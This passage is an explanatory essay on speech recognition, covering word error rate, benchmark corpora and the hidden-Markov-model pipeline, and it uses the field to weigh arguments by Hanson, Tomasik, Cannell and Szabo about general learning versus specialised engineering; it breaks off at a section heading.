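# Speech recognition as a test of whether general learning can match specialised engineering

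## What does a speech recogniser have to do, and how is it scored?

Automatic speech recognition is the conversion of speech into text by a computer. People use it to dictate messages, give commands to phones and produce captions for video. The input is a recording of rapid changes in air pressure, and the output is a string of words. Engineers built the first electronic recognisers around 1950, and speech recognition has since become a test case in a wider argument about artificial intelligence. For about forty years the best recognisers were chains of specialised parts, each the product of long research. Some writers argued from this that a general learning method, one that works on many tasks with little change, could not match such software without rediscovering comparable machinery. Neural networks that learn to go directly from sound to text have since replaced most of the chain, so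 it is now possible to check the argument against what happened.

### Why transcription is hard

*Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes Radio Rex, a toy from the 1920s, as the first machine that recognised speech. Rex was a celluloid dog on a spring, and sound energy at 500 hertz (cycles per second) released the spring. The vowel in "Rex" carries a lot of energy near that frequency, so the dog moved when its owner called its name. Presumably it also moved for other words with the same vowel.

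Speech recognition gets harder as the vocabulary grows. Recognisers have long handled yes-or-no answers and spoken digits with very high accuracy, but transcribing videos or conversations takes a vocabulary of 60,000 words or more. With 60,000 words, there are about 6 × 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-word strings. No computer can try them all, so *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, a review of four decades of work, treats recognition as a search problem as well as a pattern-matching problem.

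A large vocabulary is hard to handle because words do not always sound the same. Voices differ with age, sex and accent, and a recogniser trained only on adult speakers of a standard dialect does badly on children and on regional speech. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a review from the 1990s, gives a rule of thumb for the effect of these differences. With the same amount of training speech, a recogniser made about four times as many errors on speakers it had not been trained on as a recogniser of the same kind, trained on one person, made on that person. Matching the single-speaker result took about fifteen times as much training speech. Recording conditions add more variation, since a distant microphone in a noisy street picks up a very different signal from a headset in a quiet room.

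Even one person in one call can take different amounts of time to say the same word. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *SWITCHBOARD*, the manual for a large collection of American telephone conversations, lists estimated timings for the words at the start of one call. Within half a minute, the same caller's "and" lasts 0.08 seconds in one place and 0.26 seconds in another.

Neighbouring sounds also change each other, because the tongue and lips start moving towards the next sound before they finish the current one. Phoneticians call this coarticulation. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a phonetic transcription of a speaker saying "they're kind of in between right now". The "n" of "in" has become an "m" before the "b" of "between", and the final consonants of "kind" and "right" have disappeared. A recogniser that matched only dictionary pronunciations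 would miss all three words.

Spoken words mostly lack the spaces that separate written ones. In "grey whales", an example from *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, the sound runs from the first word into the second without a break, though listeners hear them as separate. The same vowel occurs in both words but looks different in the signal because the neighbouring sounds differ. Gaps do appear when people pause on purpose. *Hearing in Complex Environments* contrasts a slow "What are you wearing?", which has visible gaps, with a natural "Whaddya wearin'?", in which nothing marks where each word ends.

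Because no gaps mark where words begin and end, different strings of words can fit the same sound. A common example is "recognise speech", which sounds very close to "wreck a nice beach" when spoken quickly. According to the course site ApXML, a component that compares only sounds might rate the two phrases about equally. A human listener chooses between them by knowing what people tend to say and what the conversation is about. A recogniser needs a substitute for that knowledge, at least an estimate of how probable each string of words is.

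### Phonemes, samples and frames

A phoneme is one of the basic speech sounds that distinguish the words of a language. "Bay" and "day" differ in their first phoneme. English has around forty, depending on how one counts, and its spelling is a poor guide to them: the letter "c" stands for one sound in "cougar" and another in "cell". (Linguists often write "phone" for a sound as someone actually produced it and keep "phoneme" for the abstract unit. Little here depends on the distinction.)

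A computer stores speech as measurements of air pressure taken at regular intervals, not as phonemes. The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. Capturing a vibration takes at least two samples per cycle, one for the rise and one for the fall, so the highest frequency a recording can hold is half its sampling rate. Traditional telephone networks transmit only frequencies below 4,000 hertz, so 8,000 samples per second are enough for them. Recordings made with a good microphone for speech recognition commonly use 16,000.

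A single sample carries almost no information about which sound someone is making. Most recognisers therefore group the samples into frames, short stretches over which the sound stays roughly constant. A typical frame covers 25 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap and one second of speech yields 100 frames. At 16,000 samples per second, each frame contains 400 samples.

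Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "she just had a baby", a sentence from a telephone call. It lasts 1.06 seconds and contains thirteen speech sounds. At the telephone rate that is about 8,500 samples, or 106 frames, from which a recogniser has to produce five words. Each sound occupies about eight frames on average, but durations vary widely. In the Switchboard call with the variable "and", the "of" in "of course" lasts an estimated 0.02 seconds, or two frames, while "California" takes 66. The recogniser has to work out which frames belong to which sound while also working out what the sounds are.

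### Word error rate

Researchers score a recogniser by comparing its output with a transcript that people have made of the same recording, known as the reference. The standard score is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the two strings of words in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and then counts three types of mistake: a substitution is a wrong word in place of a right one, a deletion is a spoken word missing from the output, and an insertion is an output word that nobody spoke. With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the reference,

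$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "please tell the driver that Anna is running late today", and the recogniser returns "please tell driver that and a is running late today".

| Spoken | Recognised | Error |
|---|---|---|
| please tell | please tell | |
| the | (nothing) | deletion |
| driver that | driver that | |
| Anna | and | substitution |
| (nothing) | a | insertion |
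| is running late today | is running late today | |

Three errors against ten spoken words give a WER of 30%. In a real example from Jurafsky and Martin, a caller said "left the portable phone upstairs", and the recogniser produced "love to portable form of stores". Over the whole thirteen-word utterance, it made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a WER of 76.9%.

WER can exceed 100% because it divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken, and a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. If a person says "yes" and the recogniser outputs "the essay is", one substitution and two insertions give a WER of 300%. This matters in practice when a recogniser produces text from background noise or silence.

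The measure also gives every word the same weight. In the example about the driver, losing only "the" or changing only "Anna" to "Hannah" would give a WER of 10%, but the first error would do no harm, while the second might leave the driver waiting for the wrong person. According to Jurafsky and Martin, researchers broadly agree that a score that gave more weight to names and other content words would be better, but they have not found one that suits every application. WER has stayed the standard, and it was the main measure of progress in the long series of evaluations funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

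The score also depends on choices evaluators make before they count errors. They usually remove "uh" and "um", treat "I'm" and "I am" as the same, write "$100" out in words and unify British and American spelling. These steps keep a recogniser from losing marks for good transcripts, but two laboratories that apply different rules can report different figures for the same output, so small gaps between published results deserve some caution. Such gaps can also come from sampling error. Because one misheard word tends to cause errors in the words next to it, the standard significance test compares two recognisers on whole segments of speech, not on single words.

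### Switchboard and LibriSpeech

Most of the scores in later chapters come from two collections of recordings. Researchers train a recogniser on the larger part of such a collection and test it on a smaller part, the test set, which they keep out of training.

Switchboard is a collection of about 2,400 telephone conversations between strangers, containing some 3 million words. Official descriptions put its length at between 240 and 260 hours. Texas Instruments collected it in 1990 and 1991 with DARPA funding (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993, *Switchboard-1 Release 2*). A computer answered a volunteer's call, rang a second volunteer, suggested a topic and recorded the two sides on separate channels. The 543 speakers came from all over the United States, and no two spoke together more than once.

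The speech is untidy. In the call printed in the manual, one speaker says "No, not in, not in Te-, well not in Dallas, that is", the two callers talk over each other, and there are children and running water in the background. Court reporters typed most of the transcripts and other people checked them, but a later project still had to revise them. Some of a recogniser's apparent errors can therefore be errors in the reference transcript.

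LibriSpeech is much tidier. It contains about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks, which LibriVox volunteers read aloud from books out of copyright. OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*, its download page, lists 960 hours of training speech at 16,000 samples per second and separate test sets named "clean" and "other", of about five hours each. The names are slightly misleading, because the creators divided the readers by WER. They ran an existing recogniser over all the recordings, computed a WER for each reader and labelled roughly the half with the lower WERs "clean". Those readers tend to have better sound and accents closer to American English.

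For systems of about 2023 and 2024, Jurafsky and Martin give error rates of roughly 1.4% on LibriSpeech clean, 2.6% on LibriSpeech other and 5.8% on Switchboard. Much of the gap between LibriSpeech and Switchboard arises because people speak more slowly and clearly when reading aloud than when chatting. Recognisers do much worse on harder speech, such as four people at a dinner party recorded with distant microphones, where the comparable error rate was 25.5%. A low LibriSpeech score is therefore good evidence that a system can transcribe careful reading in English, but rather weak evidence that it can transcribe other kinds of speech.

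### Neural networks, training and transformers

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights are the network's parameters, and a modern speech network has many millions of them. In a recogniser, the network takes in numbers that describe the sound and outputs probabilities for letters, pieces of words or phonemes.

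Nobody sets the parameters by hand. They start at random values, and training improves them with the help of a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. For a network that writes text one letter at a time, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct letter. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every parameter at once, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

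$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this over many batches of examples, often hundreds of thousands of times.

A transformer is a type of neural network for sequences, such as a series of frames or letters. Its characteristic operation is attention. For each position in the sequence, the network computes a weight for every other position it can access, based on what the positions contain, and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. The numbers that describe the altered "n" in "in between" can therefore reflect the "b" that follows, or a word spoken several seconds earlier. The network learns the parameters that determine the weights in the same training as all its other parameters.

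## Why would a general learner have to rediscover the engineering?

Sound alone does not determine which words someone said, so a recogniser needs knowledge that is not in the recording. For decades engineers supplied that knowledge in a chain of separate parts, the engineered pipeline. A front end turned the sound wave into short numerical descriptions, an acoustic model scored how well each description fitted each speech sound, and a dictionary listed pronunciations. A language model scored how likely each string of words was, and a decoder searched for the string with the best total score.

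The parts do not look arbitrary. Engineers wrote dictionaries because English spelling is a poor guide to sound, and they built decoders because no computer can try every string of words. So one can argue that the task itself demands these parts, and that any machine that transcribes well must do the same work somewhere. Research teams took about forty years to get the parts right, with help from phonetics and from regular evaluations that showed them what worked. A general learner would start without any of this and have to find equivalent machinery among a vast number of possible programs. There is no obvious reason why it should do so with less effort than people did. Even if it succeeded, engineers could copy its discoveries into a machine that only transcribed, without using capacity on other abilities.

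This version is a reconstruction. The writers who supply its parts were mostly arguing about how quickly AI as a whole might advance, and the application to speech has to be put together from their more general remarks. It also runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- **Content:** any system that recognises speech must compute something equivalent to the pipeline's parts.
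- **Cost:** finding those parts takes something like the decades of research they took.
- **Competition:** a specialised system will always beat a general one on its own task.

The claim that a general learner must rediscover the engineering is separate from the claim that doing so takes a lot of work. A child learns to follow speech in a few years, without a research programme. Suppose the child's brain ends up computing something like phonemes and word probabilities. The first claim would then be right about children, but the second would be wrong unless evolution had already done the work. Much of the disagreement below is about whether it had.

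### Must every recogniser contain the same parts?

The content claim can be tested only if it means that the machine computes, somewhere between the sound and the text, quantities that match those in the pipeline, such as a score for each phoneme, or a probability for the next word that depends only on the words before it. No experiment could refute the looser claim that the machine knows about phonemes, because any machine that writes the right words must somehow tell "bay" from "day" and could always be described that way.

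The claim covers every possible recogniser, so one clear case of a recogniser matching the pipeline's error rate without computing any such quantities would refute it. Researchers can look for these quantities by training a much simpler program to predict them from a network's internal numbers. If the program cannot recover the phonemes from any layer, the network probably does not represent them in a straightforward way. Recovering them is weaker evidence, because a network may carry information that it never uses. Even if every good recogniser so far computed phonemes, a future one might not.

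The economist Robin Hanson gives a general reason to expect the content claim to hold. He thinks human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules, none fully general, and use many of them for each task. These modules work in our world but would fail in many other possible worlds. By the same reasoning, a good speech recogniser works well because it contains a lot of knowledge about voices, accents and word use.

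Tomasik reaches a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, drawing on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who holds that people inherit much of their capacity for language. If Chomsky is right, Tomasik argues, much of what looks like general intelligence in people is a set of inborn routines, each closely adjusted to its job, much like the programs that ordinary software engineers write. Tomasik allows that the brain may use one basic algorithm to classify sensory input, but separate structures seem to handle reward and fear. He also points out that the digestive system is complex and finely tuned, yet few people think that learning controls its development.

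Believers in general learning can accept much of this. *Steelmaning AI risk critiques* is a thread on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, where readers collected the most convincing arguments against worrying about AI. One commenter agreed with Hanson that adult brains contain many specialised modules, but held that a very general learning system builds them. If so, a network trained on speech should end up with something like phonemes, and their presence would not count against general learning. The content claim is a problem for the general learner only if the parts are hard for it to discover.

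### Does finding them take decades?

Hanson bases his claim about the effort involved on his nine years in AI research. In that time, according to a passage that Tomasik quotes, he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. For most big systems, he wrote, "overall architecture matters a lot less than getting lots of detail right". To beat its rivals at learning, a project would need to do better in hundreds of separate kinds of learning, which a small team could hardly manage. If the same is true of speech recognition, the pipeline gets its accuracy from a very large number of small decisions, so no single idea should be able to replace it.

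Tomasik thinks the brain's algorithms would also take time and experiment to tune. He considers the main alternative, a simple procedure that finds all the details automatically, but guesses that it would take a huge amount of computing to run. Evolution tuned the human brain without a designer, but it needed millions of years and, in effect, an immense amount of computing.

How much computation the search takes depends on how the learner searches. Suppose the machinery of a recogniser would fit into a program of 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 typed characters. There are 2<sup>1000</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>301</sup>, programs of that length, and a learner that tried them one at a time would never finish. Gradient descent avoids this by adjusting all the parameters together at each step instead of going through every alternative. It works only if a chain of small improvements leads from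 random parameter values to a good recogniser. Nothing guarantees in advance that such a chain exists, so the claim about how much computation the search takes has to be tested by experiment.

One might think that theory had already settled the matter in favour of general learning. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a universal predictor, a method that learns to predict any data that a computer could have produced. It considers every program whose output agrees with the data so far, and gives more weight to the shorter ones:

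$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here x is the data so far, U is a computer that can run any program, and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The sum leaves out programs with unnecessary bits at the end. To predict the next binary digit, the method compares M for the data followed by 0 with M for the data followed by 1. Programs whose output doesn't match the next digit then drop out of the sum. If a program of K bits can describe the source of the data, the predictor's expected total squared error stays below about 0.35 × K, however long the data run. AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of general intelligence, adds a rule for choosing the actions that lead to the most reward.

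A universal predictor given recordings and their transcripts would learn to transcribe without any built-in knowledge of phonemes. But no computer can calculate M, because that would require determining which programs will produce more output and which will run for ever without producing any. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no general procedure can decide this. Hutter also described AIXI(tl), a version that computers could in principle run, which considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps. Its work for each decision grows roughly as t × 2<sup>l</sup>, so at l = 1,000 it would have to try the same 10<sup>301</sup> programs as blind search.

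The mathematics therefore shows that a learner can in principle pick up speech recognition without prior knowledge of speech. It does not resolve the claim about how much time, data and computing the learning takes. People on both sides accept this. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as saying that AI would be a trivial problem if efficiency did not matter. Jacob Cannell, the leading advocate of general learning in these exchanges, calls AIXI "as dumb as a rock in any practical sense".

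Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital currency, drew a stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. A program that starts with useful facts about its environment can be exponentially faster than the universal method, so he argued that the theory of computation itself favours specialisation. This seems to prove less than he wanted, because he compared a learner that assumes almost nothing with one that assumes the right things, and many learners fall between the two. For example, a network that applies the same operation at every moment of a recording has a built-in assumption that a sound means much the same thing early and late. This is an inductive bias, an assumption that makes some solutions easier to find than others, but it is far weaker than a pronunciation dictionary.

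### Cannell's case for one learning system

Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) makes the opposing case. It argues against evolved modularity, a theory popularised by the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. The theory holds that the mind is a collection of programs that evolution shaped for separate problems, such as recognising faces or watching for predators. Cannell proposes instead that people learn all significant mental algorithms during their lives. They inherit only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout of the brain, and a small library of simple circuits.

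One of Cannell's arguments is that the genome is far too small to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. Three billion letters of DNA hold about six billion bits, or one bit for every 17,000 connections, and much of the genome serves other purposes. Evolution also produces simple designs much more easily than complicated ones. Cannell concludes that genes lay down large areas of the brain in repeating patterns, and that experience determines the rest.

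The argument rules out an inherited wiring diagram, but I doubt it rules out inherited algorithms.

Six billion bits is 750 megabytes, and the program code of a speech recogniser, without its trained numbers, takes up far less than that. Cannell grants that these considerations are hard to quantify. He also admits that one could build any amount of innate content into a learner through its prior, the assumptions it starts with, though he expects the prior to be tiny compared with what the learner acquires.

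Cannell's other evidence includes experiments on rewired brains and the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He lists speech recognition, vision, language tasks and Atari games as areas where deep learning had come to dominate the benchmarks. He took this as proof that simple architectures with general learning are a path to general AI, and perhaps the only one. (Richard Sutton's later essay "The Bitter Lesson" also counts speech among the successes of general methods.) In 2015, however, most of the best recognisers still used a neural network for only some of the work and kept the engineers' dictionary and decoder. Speech recognition was good evidence that a network could learn the acoustic model, but not yet that it could work without the other engineered parts. Team Vast's *A Decade Later* (2025) treats the progress since then as confirmation, but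 it is a post from the company Cannell founded and runs, so it is hardly neutral.

If a small team with little training in phonetics took a standard network and matched the best pipeline within a few years, that would be strong evidence against the claim that a general learner takes as much effort as specialised engineering. A fair comparison would have to include the typed transcripts, the computing, and the decades of earlier research on neural networks that the team used. A network that needs a hundred times as much transcribed speech has replaced engineering work with transcription work. A second test is a new language, for which a pipeline needs a new pronunciation dictionary and usually a new list of phonemes. If a general learner needs only new recordings and transcripts, most of the engineering work does not have to be repeated.

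### Will the specialist always win?

Szabo's main argument was economic. Modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, and computers have likewise taken over mental work one task at a time, starting with arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. He expected specialised machines to beat a general intelligence easily in the market, even if one were possible. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a blog post, quotes a paper that gives a biological version of the argument. Improving an organism for one niche often makes it worse in others, so selection tends to favour designs that fit local conditions. The blogger disagrees with the paper's conclusion, and the analogy with software is loose, since engineers can often add capacity to a program without removing any.

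Szabo also doubted that learning would achieve much outside a few convenient fields. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which improve designs by trial and selection, and found that they needed an accurate simulation of the problem to learn from. His example was John Koza, who in about twenty years of using such methods had found about twenty useful inventions, largely in electronics, where simulation is easy. This objection does not fit speech well, because a recogniser can learn from transcribed recordings, which supply both the problem and the answer, without simulating the vocal tract or a noisy street.

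Video games were an early test of the competition claim. The AI company DeepMind built a single program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen pixels, without adjustments for each game. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought one general insight had made the experts' accumulated knowledge unnecessary. Tomasik agreed that a general tool can sometimes make specialised ones obsolete all at once, but replied that there had been little pressure to build strong players for most of those games. DeepMind's program played Ms. Pac-Man below human level in 2015. Two years later, Microsoft researchers beat the game with a system they had optimised for it alone.

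Tomasik expected messier problems to favour specialised systems even more. He argued that no simple AI system running on a few machines would reproduce the data and finely tuned algorithms behind Google's search engine. Speech recognition is a better test of this than Atari. Companies and governments had pushed for lower error rates for decades, so the specialised systems were already strong, and the recorded phone calls in Switchboard are very messy data.

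A general system that beat the best specialised recogniser on the same recordings would refute the claim that specialists always win, but not everything Szabo said about markets, where price, speed and power consumption matter as well as accuracy. A small recogniser that runs on a phone using little power may outsell a large general model that makes fewer mistakes.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another forum post, raises the worry more abstractly, suggesting that every computable version of AIXI might perform poorly next to a specialist. It also offers counterarguments, such as connecting many specialists into a network or building a system that is very good at writing programs for specific tasks. The second possibility makes the comparison hard to judge. If a general system writes a specialised recogniser, the specialist is still better at transcription, but no human engineer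 had to design it.

### How general is a neural network?

All of this assumes that a neural network is a general learner, which a critic of Cannell in the *Steelmaning* thread denied. The critic argued that deep networks are simple learning algorithms that researchers fit closely to each task by choosing the network's layout and setting hyperparameters, such as the number of layers and the size of each training step. In the critic's view, only a few people could do this well enough to get the best results. The thread does not discuss speech recognition directly, but the critic said that researchers did not use the same network for images and audio because it would not have worked very well. The critic expected progress to come from better vision networks and better language networks, each with its own built-in structure, rather than from better neural networks in general.

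The defender of the universal learning hypothesis in the thread, evidently Cannell, agreed that network designs had plenty of room for improvement. But he defined a neural network broadly, as any simulated circuit of units with continuous values whose weights a universal learning algorithm adjusts. On that definition, adding a memory or a special layout doesn't make a system any less of a neural network. The critic objected that one could stretch such a definition to cover any machine learning system. This is a good objection, because if every modification counts as general learning, no result could favour specialisation.

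The critic's best example has held up less well. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, combined many different components, and the critic was confident that a single deep network with the same computing power would do worse. Single networks trained on general text now answer much harder questions than Watson could, though they use far more computing.

LessWrong readers had argued about the same problem in 2013. One suggested that AI researchers were producing algorithms for one domain at a time, whereas a general intelligence could construct algorithms across domains. This reader compared existing research to proving famous theorems one by one, where each proof helps only a little with the next.

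Another participant replied with a counterexample from theoretical computer science. In a constraint satisfaction problem, one chooses values that break as few rules as possible, such as colours for a map where neighbouring countries must differ. A single algorithm gives the best known approximation guarantee for all such problems in which each rule involves only a few values. One can still call constraint satisfaction a narrow task, but the participant warned that the same reasoning could be used to call ever broader abilities narrow, up to human intelligence or even beyond it.

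A third participant gave an example closer to speech. His office-mate, who had never taken a linguistics class, was building a program to interpret the meaning of sentences. The office-mate was following people who did know linguistics, and the method still needed tuning for the task, but it required rather little knowledge of language. The participant agreed that few systems worked in more than one domain. A method can therefore be general even if each system built with it does only one job.

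A network trained only to transcribe English is specialised, but the method behind it may be general. One way to judge the method's generality is to ask how much of it could be reused for another task, such as labelling photographs. Gradient descent would need no change, while a pronunciation dictionary would be useless. The network's layout and the choice of input features fall somewhere in between.

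## What machinery did the engineered pipeline contain?

The engineered pipeline combined specialised and general methods. People had written some parts by hand, using what they knew about speech and hearing. Other parts were statistical methods that work on many kinds of data and learn their parameters from examples. How much a general learner would have had to rediscover depends on which parts were specialised.

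Kaldi, a free toolkit from 2011, is a convenient example of a mature system because its creators built it largely from methods that were already standard. *The Kaldi Speech Recognition Toolkit* (Povey, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2011) reports that a basic version, trained on people reading aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*, reached a WER of 11.8% on a 1992 test set. A Cambridge system published in 1994 had scored 11.1% on the same test, with some help from separate models for men and women. The core of the pipeline had evidently changed little in seventeen years. *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2007) describes similar continuity in the decade before its publication and attributes that decade's steady progress to refinements within the basic framework.

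Suppose someone takes 0.7 seconds to say "stop that" into a good microphone. The recogniser receives 11,200 samples, which it groups into about 70 overlapping frames.

### From samples to features

The front end replaces the 400 samples in each frame with a few dozen numbers, called features. It first multiplies the samples by a curve that falls towards zero at both ends of the frame, because an abrupt cut would add frequencies that were not in the speech. A Fourier transform then measures how much energy the frame contains at each frequency.

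People hear differences between low frequencies much more finely than differences between high ones. The mel scale imitates this. It is roughly linear below 1,000 hertz and logarithmic above, and a common formula for it is

$$m(f) = 1127 \, \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

where f is the frequency in hertz. The step from 200 to 300 hertz covers 119 mels, while the step from 4,000 to 4,100 covers only 24. The front end adds up the energy in 20 or so overlapping bands that are evenly spaced in mels, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. It then takes the logarithm of each total. The logarithm compresses the huge range of sound energies, and it turns the effect of a different microphone, which multiplies the energy in each band, into a constant that the system can subtract. For a whole recording, these numbers make up the log-mel spectrogram.

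The last step is a cosine transform. If X<sub>k</sub> is the log energy in band k and there are K bands, the i-th coefficient is

$$c_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} X_k \cos\!\left(\frac{i\,(k - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\pi}{K}\right)$$

Coefficients with a low i describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends on the position of the tongue and lips. Those with a high i describe fine ripples, many of which come from the pitch of the voice. Keeping only the first twelve or so therefore discards most of the information about pitch. That does little harm in English, but Chinese uses pitch to tell words apart, so even this step assumes something about the language. The remaining coefficients are called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs.

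The first evidence for MFCCs was quite thin. Davis and Mermelstein (1980), in *Comparison of Parametric Representations for Monosyllabic Word Recognition in Continuously Spoken Sentences*, compared five kinds of features on 52 one-syllable words, which they cut by hand from sentences read by two men. With ten MFCCs per frame, a simple recogniser identified 96.5% of one man's words and 95.0% of the other's. The same calculation on an ordinary frequency scale gave 94.7% and 87.6%. Davis and Mermelstein warned that the ranking might not hold for recognisers organised differently, but MFCCs became perhaps the most widely used features in the field.

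In 1990 Hynek Hermansky published an alternative to MFCCs, perceptual linear prediction (PLP), which builds in more facts about hearing, such as a cube-root curve that compresses sound energy. Gales and Young rate its advantage as small, and clearest in noisy recordings. It is uncertain whether such features work because they imitate the ear. Richardson and Hunt tested a variant of PLP in *A Comparison of PLP-RPS and PLP-IMELDA Acoustic Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition* and concluded that it succeeded because it approximately had a useful statistical property, not because it modelled perception. If that holds more widely, a learner could find equally good features in recordings without any built-in knowledge of hearing.

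Energies in neighbouring bands tend to rise and fall together, and the cosine transform removes most of this correlation. The acoustic model described below can then treat each feature separately, storing 39 variances for a typical sound instead of 780 variances and covariances. The transform therefore has little to do with hearing, and a recogniser with a different acoustic model might not need it. In their handbook chapter *Speech Recognition*, Renals and Hain describe the features and the acoustic models as having evolved together.

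Engineers also added information about change over time. A standard frame had twelve MFCCs and a measure of energy, plus the rate at which each of these thirteen numbers was changing and the rate at which that rate was changing, for a total of 39. Sadaoki Furui introduced these additions in 1986, and they improved accuracy substantially. By 2011 Kaldi had a partly learned substitute, which could join nine neighbouring frames and apply a projection, computed from the training data, that kept the 40 combinations most useful for telling sounds apart. In Povey and colleagues' test, the WER was 12.2% with the learned projection and 12.5% with the hand-designed rates of change, a small difference but enough to show that the engineers' formula was not essential.

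### The equation behind the rest of the system

The rest of the pipeline looks for the word string W that is most probable given the features X. That probability is difficult to model directly, so the system uses Bayes' rule to split it in two:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(W \mid X) = \arg\max_W P(X \mid W)\,P(W)$$

Bayes' rule also involves P(X), but P(X) is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which one is chosen. The acoustic model, with the help of the dictionary, estimates P(X|W), the probability that someone saying W would produce these features. The language model estimates P(W), the probability that someone would say W. James Baker and a team at IBM developed this approach in the 1970s, when its main rivals were systems built on hand-written linguistic rules.

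In the example, "stop that" and "stopped at" differ in a single phoneme, so the language model may have to decide between them.

Working systems modified the equation. According to Gales and Young, they multiplied the logarithm of P(W) by a factor between 8 and 20, which engineers found by trial, and usually subtracted a small penalty for every word. The factor compensates for the acoustic model's treatment of each frame as independent evidence. Neighbouring frames overlap and contain largely the same information, so without the factor the acoustic scores would far outweigh the language model's.

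### Hidden Markov models and Gaussian mixtures

The acoustic model has to match sounds of unpredictable length. It represents each phoneme by a hidden Markov model (HMM), usually with three states that stand roughly for its beginning, middle and end. At every frame the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next one. A drawn-out vowel simply stays longer in each state. (The design doesn't suit very short sounds, because every phoneme takes at least three frames. The "of" in the Switchboard call, with an estimated length of two frames, would not fit.)

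"Stop that" has seven phonemes, so its model is a chain of 21 states plus silence at each end. For one particular path s through the states, the probability of the path and the features together is

$$P(X, s \mid W) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} a_{s_{t-1} s_t}\; b_{s_t}(x_t)$$

The term a is the probability of moving from one state to the next, and b scores how well the features x<sub>t</sub> of frame t fit the current state. Adding up the probabilities of all paths through the states gives P(X|W). The formula assumes that each frame depends only on the current state, and each state only on the one before. Both assumptions are false for real speech, since the tongue cannot jump from one position to another, but they keep the calculations manageable.

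The score b comes from a Gaussian mixture. A single Gaussian is a bell curve, which describes a sound by a typical value and a spread for each feature. One curve is too simple when men, women and speakers with different accents produce the same phoneme in different ways, so the model adds several together:

$$b_j(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} c_{jm}\; \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_{jm}, \Sigma_{jm})$$

Each bell curve m of state j has a mean μ, a spread Σ and a weight c. The training data determine all three. Neither the states nor the bell curves are specific to speech. People mainly contributed the list of phonemes and the left-to-right order of the states.

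Training has to overcome a circular problem. To find the average features of a "t", one has to know which frames are "t", and to recognise those frames one needs the average. Expectation-maximisation, which the statistician Arthur Dempster and colleagues described in general form in 1977, solves this in rounds. The current model first estimates how likely each state is to have produced each frame. Every state then gets new averages, in which each frame counts in proportion to that probability:

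$$\mu_j = \frac{\sum_t \gamma_t(j)\, x_t}{\sum_t \gamma_t(j)}$$

where γ<sub>t</sub>(j) is the probability that state j produced frame t. A frame that is 80% likely to be "s" and 20% likely to be "t" contributes 0.8 of a frame to one average and 0.2 to the other. In the method that Gales and Young describe, all phonemes start out identical, with the mean and spread of the whole training set. The known order of the words is enough to pull them apart over a few rounds. No round can make the training recordings less probable under the model, although the process may stop short of the best possible solution.

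The system can be trained with transcripts and a pronunciation dictionary, without labels that show where each phoneme begins and ends. So even in the 1980s, the engineered pipeline learned much of its model of English sounds from data.

### Phonemes in context

One model per phoneme is too crude, because neighbouring sounds change each other. Gales and Young note that "mood" and "cool" have the same vowel in the dictionary, but the vowel sounds very different in each word because of the consonants around it. In "stop that", the "th" suppresses the small burst of air that normally ends a "p".

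Engineers responded with triphones, which model each phoneme separately for every possible pair of neighbours. With 45 phonemes there are 45<sup>3</sup>, or 91,125, triphones, and many of them seldom or never occur in the training data. The system therefore lets similar triphones share states. A decision tree groups them with yes-or-no questions such as "Is the sound on the left a nasal?", using at each step the question that best separates the recorded data. For example, the middle of the vowel in "town" may share a state with the middle of the same vowel after an "s". A large system has between 1,000 and 10,000 shared states, and the trees also assign states to triphones absent from the training data.

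Decision trees for this purpose date from 1991 to 1994, and phoneticians originally supplied the questions. Renals and Hain report that automatic grouping repeatedly did better than grouping by phonetic knowledge. The standard Kaldi recipes also generated the questions automatically, by clustering phonemes that sounded alike. The idea that context matters came from phonetics, but by 2011 systems could learn the details from data.

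*Speech Recognition with Weighted Finite-State Transducers* (Mohri, Pereira and Riley, 2008) describes a recogniser for business news that had 7,208 different states with up to twelve Gaussians each. With 39 features per frame, that comes to as many as 6.8 million learned numbers. Some systems of the time also used small neural networks to score phonemes, and larger networks soon replaced the Gaussians.

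### The dictionary

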